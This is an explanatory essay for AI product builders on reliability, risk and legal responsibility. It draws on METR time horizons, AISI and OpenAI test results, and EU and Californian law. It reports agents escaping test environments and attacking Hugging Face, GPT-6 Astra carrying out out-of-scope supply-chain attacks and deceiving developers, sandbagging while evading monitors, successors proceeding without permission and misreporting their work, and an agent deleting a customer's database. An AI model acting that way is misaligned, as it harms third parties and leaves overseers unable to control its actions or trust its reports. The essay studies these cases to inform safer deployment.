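If product failures and loss of control were separate problems, we might expect separate bodies of research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of published work. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, summary or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading.

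They sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

- noise and unusual data, such as wrongly labelled examples
- lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect
- badly specified systems, built to the wrong requirements
- lack of control, including agents whose goals don't match human preferences
- unsafe exploration, when an agent does damage while learning
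- deliberate attacks on a model
- conditions that change after training
- undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction

The few papers that dealt directly with extinction were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research has grown out of ordinary engineering, in which people have long worked to make aircraft and power stations reliable. They don't want work on existential risk to stop, but they worry that treating the field as a campaign against extinction puts off researchers who care about safety and doubt that AI will cause extinction.

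Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search partly determined what they found. Statisticians normally call a method "robust" if it copes with noisy data, so a search for that word will find many papers about noisy data. They acknowledge that they left out most work that hadn't been peer reviewed, along with the online forums where people discuss loss of control most. Much of the developers' own research also appears outside journals, and the review predates nearly all of today's agents. It is good evidence that a lot of practical safety research exists, but weak evidence about how much of the field concerns extinction.

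Work on one problem doesn't necessarily help with the other, even though both belong to the same field. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda from 2020, claimed only that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, and the reverse doesn't follow. A method for recognising damaged sofas in blurry photographs would help the retailer process returns but wouldn't stop an agent falsifying its own records. Better tools for working out why a model acted as it did would help with both. Kasirzadeh gives a similar example in her earlier paper. Researchers first wanted interpretable models largely because of social harms such as bias, and people worried about extinction now study the inner workings of models for their own purposes.

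Builders who want their work to help prevent both product failures and loss of control therefore need to choose it carefully. Limits on an agent's tools protect a product very well, but agents that had got past such limits attacked Hugging Face. Training an agent to stop when it can't do a task within the rules would be useful both in commercial products and in the laboratory.

### What would settle it

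The obvious test is to repeat the break-in experiments with the faults removed. Testers would seal the environment, give only solvable tasks, state which systems are off limits, and count how often agents still look for a way out. OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so its hundredfold reduction doesn't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show what would have happened if every task had been solvable.

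Testers could also tell agents in one set of runs that everything is simulated, and in another that some systems belong to real people. If agents reliably stopped in the second set, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible. AISI still can't say when its agent realised that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed. However, a model may not believe what testers tell it. Mythos 5 saw evidence that it was on the real internet, but reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

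Evidence about training would be even more valuable, and only the developers can produce it. The Decoder lists the questions that METR wants independent investigators to answer after an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies address its causes. The August investigation did not cover these questions. The clearest evidence would come from training two similar models, rewarding cheating in one and preventing it in the other, and then giving both the same hacking test. This would repeat Anthropic's experiment with less artificial materials, but would be expensive to run on a leading model.

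Data from deployed products could supply the missing numbers. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but product owners don't routinely look for it. If companies published how many agent sessions they monitored, in how many the agent exceeded its permissions, and in how many of those it concealed this, people could see whether customers encounter a milder form of the behaviour found in testing. Many careless deletions but no concealment across a million sessions would be strong evidence that product failures and loss of control don't have the same causes.

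Fixes for these failures may give builders the most useful evidence. Because of the break-in, OpenAI is now training its models to report an impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of trying ever more questionable methods. An agent that did this would also have helped PocketOS. If models trained this way also sabotage and conceal less in unrelated tests, the faults probably have a common cause, and work on ordinary reliability does reduce the risk of losing control. If the models only get better at giving up, developers will have to tackle sabotage and concealment separately.

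## Whether better models need less caution

David C compared language models to software in beta, implying that later versions might deserve more trust, and many builders look forward to those versions. A refund cap that seems sensible when a model gets one order in 25 wrong may seem a nuisance when the error rate falls to one in 1,000. Other practitioners reply that companies rarely leave a better model in the same job. In their view, companies stop reviewing its work and connect it to more systems, so its mistakes become rarer but do more damage.

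People disagree partly because they use "better" to mean different things. Capability is what a model can do, such as calculating a partial refund on a damaged sofa. Reliability is how often it gets the refund right. Exposure is how much damage a failure can do, which depends on how many orders the assistant handles, how much money it can move and whether anyone checks first. A new model is usually more capable and may be more reliable. Exposure mostly changes when the retailer uses the model differently, although the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test showed that a capable enough model can gain access it wasn't given.

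### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to settle a complaint, and any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, of its jobs correctly. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is about 95 per cent. That improvement would barely show in a test of single steps, but it cuts failures from 39 jobs in 100 to 5.

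This supports the optimists as long as the jobs stay the same length. If the retailer responds by giving the agent 500-step jobs, the success rate falls back to 61 per cent.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Recovery can help as much as a better model. If a check after each step finds and repairs nine errors in ten, an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right does as well as an unchecked agent that gets 99.9 per cent right. Programmers benefit because they can test code and undo changes, whereas an agent cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer.

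Errors can also cluster. An agent might misunderstand one 50-step job in 100 and get every step of it wrong, but do the other 99 perfectly. It would then get 99 per cent of its steps right and also complete 99 per cent of its jobs correctly. A builder who wants to know how often an agent finishes its work therefore has to test whole jobs.

### Success half the time, and four times in five

METR tests models on whole jobs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it.

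The horizons people quote are usually the task lengths at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR's chart reached about 16 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent standard "does not address reliable performance". A retailer, for example, would be unlikely to keep an assistant that settled only half its complaints correctly.

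METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success, which are much shorter. In November 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed 50 per cent of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimates were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a much longer horizon at 50 per cent and a slightly shorter one at 80, though the five-minute difference is too small to mean much. Both models are now old, but their results show that a model with a longer 50 per cent horizon isn't necessarily more dependable on short tasks.

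Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon was less than a tenth of its 50 per cent horizon. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, the ratio would be about a third (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). A likely reason for the difference is that some short tasks contain a step the model can't do. Even if the risk were the same in every minute, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of only 14 minutes at 99 per cent. That is an extrapolation, and Marcus points out that there is no data for success rates that high.

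The estimates are also rough. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

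METR's tasks also differ from the retailer's work. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, software scores the tasks automatically and very few penalise mistakes along the way, so an agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it can still pass. But Witkin accepts that the 80 per cent horizons have grown about as fast as the 50 per cent ones, so models have become more reliable at tasks of a given length, at least on tasks like these.

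The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks that software can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

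In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is growing. He cites OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks. The length of task that its models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is closer to a builder's experience, but it covers only a few months at one company, where staff probably gave each new model harder work.

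### Whether reliability has kept up

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from success. The team, which also includes Narayanan, borrowed its standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and asked four questions about each:

- Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task?
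- Does it cope with small changes, such as a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"?
- Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong?
- How much harm does it do when it fails?

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability barely improved. The leading developers' models scored similarly, so a builder could not have solved the problem by switching suppliers.

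The result depends partly on how the team defines reliability. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that improves from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time therefore gets a lower consistency score.

This reflects a real difference, because a builder can plan around a task the assistant always fails more easily than one it manages only some of the time. But it means that some of the flat trend may come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The overall score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by different routes, which would matter more to a bank's auditors than to a furniture shop. The study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

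AISI has since recorded a case where reliability rose abruptly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

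The test was easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that progress like this "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Even if the retailer keeps the same assistant with the same permissions for a year, its risk will grow if attackers get better models.

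### Hallucination and prompt injection in newer models

Newer models don't always hallucinate less. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33 per cent of the questions in a test about people, against 16 per cent for its predecessor, o1. It also gave more correct answers, 59 per cent against 47, because it attempted more questions. A customer who wants an answer might prefer o3, unless they will act on it without checking. Both models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products, but a builder can still face a choice between a model that answers more questions and one that gives fewer false answers.

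Models have become better at resisting deliberate attacks, though unevenly. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute's testers had needed several hours to find a general way round a newer model's safety rules (a "universal jailbreak"), compared with minutes for an earlier model. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, and it will deter many casual abusers. But a criminal can still spend several hours on an attack, and the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

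OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. It gives no rates, so the claim is hard for a builder to use. Suppose an injection that used to work one time in ten now works one time in a hundred. A customer who pastes in strange text by accident is much safer, but an attacker who can send 300 messages, each with an independent chance of working, still has a 95 per cent chance that at least one will work.

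The next public version of Astra lost some of this progress. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Builders who assume that each release keeps the previous one's protections may therefore be wrong.

### Conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

The evidence on whether newer models stay within their instructions is harder to reconcile. On 28 September 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software other people rely on.

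Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on a target outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Astra invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally attacked targets outside the scope after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

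These percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill. If two models each began an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but one finished nearly every attack and the other only a fifth, the results would look much like AISI's. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often. Either way, the owner of the attacked software would be worse off with Astra.

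Astra's one better habit was that it often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply probably didn't come from a person. A retailer could easily create the same problem by setting up a similar automatic reply for when nobody is on duty.

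OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) describes a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks without additional safeguards. In another test, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks and counted signs of serious misbehaviour.

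| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: exceeded its authorised scope on a difficult or impossible task | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in programming tasks | For comparison | About half as many |

All three results can be correct. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack when it prepared Astra for release, so the model's success in a similar situation isn't surprising. AISI considers past incidents useful for designing tests, but says that finding new kinds of failure is an open problem. AISI's main reservation about its result is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

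The zero calls for particular care because tests that find no failures can't rule out occasional ones. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without anyone noticing. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. But a builder who relies on monitoring needs to know both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor will catch it. Astra seems to misbehave less often than Sol but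 to be harder to catch when it does.

Progress since Astra has been mixed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it sometimes continued without asking permission and sometimes misreported what it had done. However, it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. A builder wants an agent that keeps trying after a failed search, but the same persistence can lead it to try a key it found in somebody else's file. Making agents better at finishing jobs may therefore make them overstep more often, unless training also teaches them when to stop.

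Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi sees the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects a more capable model to be harder to test and to pose a bigger challenge.

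### How a better model gets a bigger job

Yaron's survey showed that builders are giving models more powers at the same time. More than a third of the teams surveyed also let people who aren't developers release software features, mostly small or internal ones, and 17 per cent said such people regularly release features to customers. Some of these people will be less able to spot faults in what the model wrote.

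Lower prices increase exposure too. Cost regularly limits how ambitiously 40 per cent of Yaron's respondents use AI, and sometimes limits another 36 per cent. When models become cheaper, many of these teams will presumably use them more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises token prices 20 per cent below those of GPT-6 Astra, and a higher score on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If a company responds to a two-thirds price cut by running three times as many tasks, an agent that makes half as many errors per task will make 50 per cent more errors in total.

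Companies buy better models to give them more work. Whether a better model needs less caution depends on whether it has improved enough for the job it gets.

### An invented support assistant

A simple formula makes the comparison:

monthly loss = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × loss per uncaught error

In an invented example, a shop has an assistant that drafts replies to customers, and an employee reviews every draft. The shop then replaces the assistant with a better model, which issues refunds itself without review. Later checks or honest customers reveal only a few of the new model's mistakes in time.

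| | Reviewed assistant | Unreviewed successor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 800 | 100 |
| Share not caught | 10% | 80% |
| Uncaught errors | 80 | 80 |
| Loss per uncaught error | $15 | $200 |
| Monthly loss | $1,200 | $16,000 |

The successor makes an eighth as many errors but loses 13 times as much money. Removing the review cancels the improvement in the model, so 80 errors a month still get through, and each one now costs far more. To bring the loss back to $1,200 with the same powers and no review, the successor would have to make fewer than 4 errors in 10,000 actions.

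The optimists would be right if the shop changed only the model and kept the old job and review. The successor would make 100 errors, 10 would get past review, and the shop would lose $150 a month. If the shop also allowed refunds but kept a review that caught 90 per cent of errors, it would lose $2,000 a month.

The shop might still be right to drop the review. If checking each reply takes two minutes and the reviewer costs $24 an hour, reviewing 20,000 replies costs $16,000 a month. Without the review, the shop loses an extra $14,800 to errors but saves $16,000 in wages, so it comes out $1,200 ahead. A refund limit would increase that gain at almost no cost.

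Of the four numbers in the formula, the share of errors not caught is probably the hardest to measure, because missed errors go unrecorded. In the Microsoft study that van der Maden and colleagues summarise, many teams had no effective way to evaluate variable models beyond basic health checks. A shop could estimate the share by having someone carefully re-examine a few hundred randomly chosen actions, or by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. It should repeat this after changing the model, because a reviewer who sees one mistake in 200 replies will probably pay less attention than one who sees eight.

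### What the average leaves out

Averages hide rare, very large failures. Suppose the successor also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of refunding every order on file, at a cost of $5 million. This adds only $5,000 a month to the average loss, but a single such failure will put the shop out of business if it doesn't have $5 million. The shop's own records probably wouldn't show the danger, because there is a 94 per cent chance that five years will pass without such a failure.

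Rabanser and colleagues' measure of safety has the same problem. It is one minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4 per cent of jobs scores 0.99. So does an agent that commits one of the most severe (severity 1) in 1 per cent of jobs, though no sensible builder would treat the two alike. The team therefore keeps safety out of its overall reliability score and treats any decline in it as a separate warning. They note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Agents that delete databases fall far short of that standard, and few products need to meet it, but it gives an idea of how reliable a system must be when failure is intolerable.

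Averages also hide faults that many products share. If 1,000 shops each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month, and the failures are independent, about ten shops will have one each month, and very rarely more than 20. An insurer could cover the losses, and customers could shop elsewhere. But if the risk comes from a single fault in a model that all 1,000 use, none of them will have a failure in 99 months out of 100, and all of them will in the other month. The average is ten failures a month in both cases.

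Better models may make this worse, since a model that is clearly ahead attracts more products. Yaron found that 87 per cent of teams use more than one model, but most commonly by giving each kind of task to a different model. If the model that handles refunds fails, having another one for product descriptions is little help. Running two developers' models on the same refund and comparing the results would catch more faults, at extra cost, but would still miss mistakes that both models make, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

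## Who is responsible for which risk

If a fault in one popular model affects 1,000 shops on the same day, each shop has to answer to its own customers, even though none could have found or fixed the fault. Many builders respond by having the product team handle product risks, such as wrong refunds and leaked orders, and leaving long-run risks to model developers and governments.

This division of responsibility has a lot in its favour. A furniture retailer that rents a model can't retrain it or delay the next one, and nobody gains if the two people who look after its website spend their time on the risks of superintelligence. Similarly, a minicab firm can't correct a design fault in its cars' engines, so we expect it to service the brakes and check its drivers' licences, and leave engine design to the manufacturer and the regulator.

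A builder decides what its agent can access and what it can do with that access. This makes the builder more like someone who buys an engine and builds the vehicle around it than like a minicab firm, which buys a finished car.

Several companies can share responsibility for even an ordinary product failure. PocketOS, Cursor (which supplied the agent), Anthropic (the model) and Railway (the cloud storage) could each probably have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. Developers aren't solely responsible for long-run risk either, because the damage from a disobedient model depends heavily on what customers have connected it to.

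### Risks that fall between teams

Even within a single company, it can be unclear who is responsible. Of the 35 IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, eight worried that nobody could say who was accountable for an agent's actions. One worked on an agent with parts built by several teams, so when an action failed, it was hard to tell whose part was at fault.

Fifteen people said they had limited responsibility for a risk, because another team had built the component or because they thought the matter was outside their job. One developer, who said "I'm the tech guy", would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but considered anything beyond that the organisation's responsibility and called regulation "not really my concern".

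That is a reasonable thing for one engineer to say, provided someone else at the company is handling regulation. Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw. The team that built the tool knew about the flaw but had other priorities, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Everyone knew who was responsible for this risk, but the responsible team had little reason to fix the flaw, and the people exposed to it had no authority to do so.

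The developers also disagreed about how responsible users are for an agent's mistakes. One described an agent as just a tool, and said that if it worked badly, "the office worker is to blame". Another thought a company shouldn't fire an employee over an agent's mistake.

Users feel this uncertainty too. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law, healthcare and finance about using language models at work. Many treated everything a model wrote as an unverified draft, and one analyst complained that this merely added to the "auditing" workload. A company lawyer said the firm had no formal policy, which left staff in a "gray area". Hu and colleagues describe a broken chain of responsibility from developer to user, which leaves the user feeling exposed and powerless. They chose people under heavy pressure to follow rules and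 recruited them in 2024, so the problem may be less severe elsewhere or have eased since.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT, asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries who is responsible for which risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

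For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Even with practical, cost-effective precautions, they put five risks above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

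The researchers didn't ask for the combined chance of a catastrophe and warn against inferring one from these figures, since the risks are probably linked and some of the categories overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9^18). If they all came true together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. A catastrophe in this study could also be purely financial, and would usually fall far short of extinction. People who study a danger tend to rate it higher than successful forecasters do. Most of this panel (79 per cent) came from Europe or North America.

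The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation or person were for each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how vulnerable each was:

- Developers of general-purpose models got a typical (median) responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for most.
- Members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. Users were about as vulnerable.
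- Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for vulnerability to most risks, and comparatively low for responsibility.

Deployers are organisations that put AI into their own products or services. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a large panel, concludes that action by deployers would come "too late" or at "too small a scale" to prevent the worst harms. One expert compared the situation to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

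The support for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers never asked which precautions work, so the conclusion is their own interpretation. The experts themselves gave deployers moderate to high responsibility for many risks. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines deployer broadly enough to cover both a bank with thousands of engineers and our furniture shop. Each responsibility score also combined whether an organisation ought to act, whether it has the skills to, and how far it contributes to the harm. A single score therefore can't show that a retailer that gives an agent too much power ought to act and contributes to the harm, but may lack the skills to act.

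The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Banks are deployers, so it would presumably welcome the finding that most of the responsibility lies elsewhere, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

The researchers see two ways shared responsibility could work out. Several organisations might each add a layer of protection, so that one catches what another misses. Or each might assume that the others are dealing with the risk, which the researchers call an accountability sink. They want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility, with everyone else adding further protection. In aviation and medicine, compulsory standards and lawsuits push the responsible companies to protect people who can't protect themselves. For AI, they say, such arrangements are new or missing.

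### An airline and its chatbot

The law is clearest about a company's duties to its own customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, ruled out claims after travel.

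Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48, and won the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

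The ruling has become a standard warning to builders, but it decided less than people often suppose. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well not have used a large language model. Moffatt won on negligence, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. A company that tested its assistant thoroughly could at least argue that it had taken such care. Air Canada also claimed that its contract protected it but failed to produce the relevant part, so a better-prepared company might do better.

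Rivers didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. The passenger didn't need to know who that was, which is a sensible rule for customers, but the builder still has to settle the matter with its supplier.

### Three roles in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, which use a system under their own authority. One company can have more than one role. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the definition of a provider, which includes anyone who puts a system into service under their own name, even for free. A retailer that builds an assistant on a rented model and serves European customers would therefore probably be both the provider and the deployer of the assistant, while the model's developer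 would be the provider of the model.

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
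| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor and oversee it, keep logs, and suspend it and report if it becomes dangerous | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The first two dates come from the law firms CMS (2026) and Cobalt. The two later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, the earlier of these applies to uses such as employment, education and credit, and the later to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

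A sofa-refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so most of the Act would not apply to it. If the retailer used the same model to sort job applications, it would face far more duties, but not until December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives builders a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even though the technology needs regular correction.

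The new ban on sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026, divides responsibility for a single risk between providers and deployers. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to make such images, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. For example, a shop that edits product photographs with an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards does not break the rule, even if the generator produces a prohibited picture by accident.

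The Act also requires the supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. A deployer that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first and then the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. Rules like these would have been useful to the IBM team with the faulty tool, although they apply between companies and the team's dispute was internal.

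### A state law for the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, deals with long-run risk more directly. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Act also protects employees who report safety concerns. Under the Act, catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's or user's control, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

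California's lawmakers have in effect written the division of labour into law, since nearly every product builder falls below both thresholds. But the Act mostly requires developers to disclose what they do. A developer may publish a weak plan, and the state can't use the Act to stop a release, a power authorities would have under Amodei's proposals. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $500 million in revenue would notice but could easily afford.

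### What contracts and insurance leave behind

A retailer that has to compensate a customer would probably recover very little from its model's developer. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms generally capped their liability at what a business had paid them in the previous 12 months, and left it to the business to check the model's output. Both companies offered to defend businesses against some copyright claims, but that would not cover a wrong refund.

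Suppose the retailer pays £400 a month for its model, and the contract caps the developer's liability at twelve months' fees. The retailer could recover at most £4,800, even if the assistant had paid out £500,000 in refunds overnight. It would also have to show that the developer was at fault, and the developer would ask why the assistant had an unlimited refund tool. A bank or a large software company may be able to negotiate better terms, but a furniture shop generally accepts the standard ones.

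Developers have a good reason to cap their liability, since one that charges a few pounds for a million words can't insure every use its customers might find for them. But if a flaw in the model costs 1,000 shops £100,000 each, the developer might owe them £4.8 million in total, and the shops would bear the other £95.2 million. The contracts therefore weaken the developer's incentive to fix the flaw, which the shops can't fix themselves.

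Builders can't rely on insurance to cover these losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Insurers have reason to be wary, since a fault in a shared model could bring them thousands of claims at once. Because the clauses are optional, a builder needs to check its own policy. It also has reason to ask specifically about money an agent gives away, since a policy that covers injury to customers may not cover that.

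### What a product team can do

Some of the most useful precautions are also within a small team's power:

| Measure | Effect on product risk | Possible effect on long-run risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limits the damage from mistakes and prompt injection | Leaves fewer systems for an uncontrolled agent to use | The agent does less, and someone has to maintain the limits |
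| Human approval | Stops some harmful actions before they happen | Keeps people practised at refusing an agent | Wages, delay and careless approvals |
| Choice of supplier | Can reduce errors and successful attacks | Rewards developers that test and disclose more | Testing and switching, and perhaps a weaker model |
| Incident reporting | Helps the supplier fix faults | Gives developers evidence of misconduct outside the laboratory | Staff time, privacy checks and embarrassment |

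Permissions come first because they work even when the team has misjudged the model, which is the point of David C's rule about the worst case. Nine of the IBM developers controlled which data or tools their agents could use. Some gave an agent only the access that its user had. One team's agent could read a confidential sales database and search the web with Google. The team banned using the two together because the agent might have put customers' details into a search. Another team made its agent's actions reversible, though other developers said this isn't always possible.

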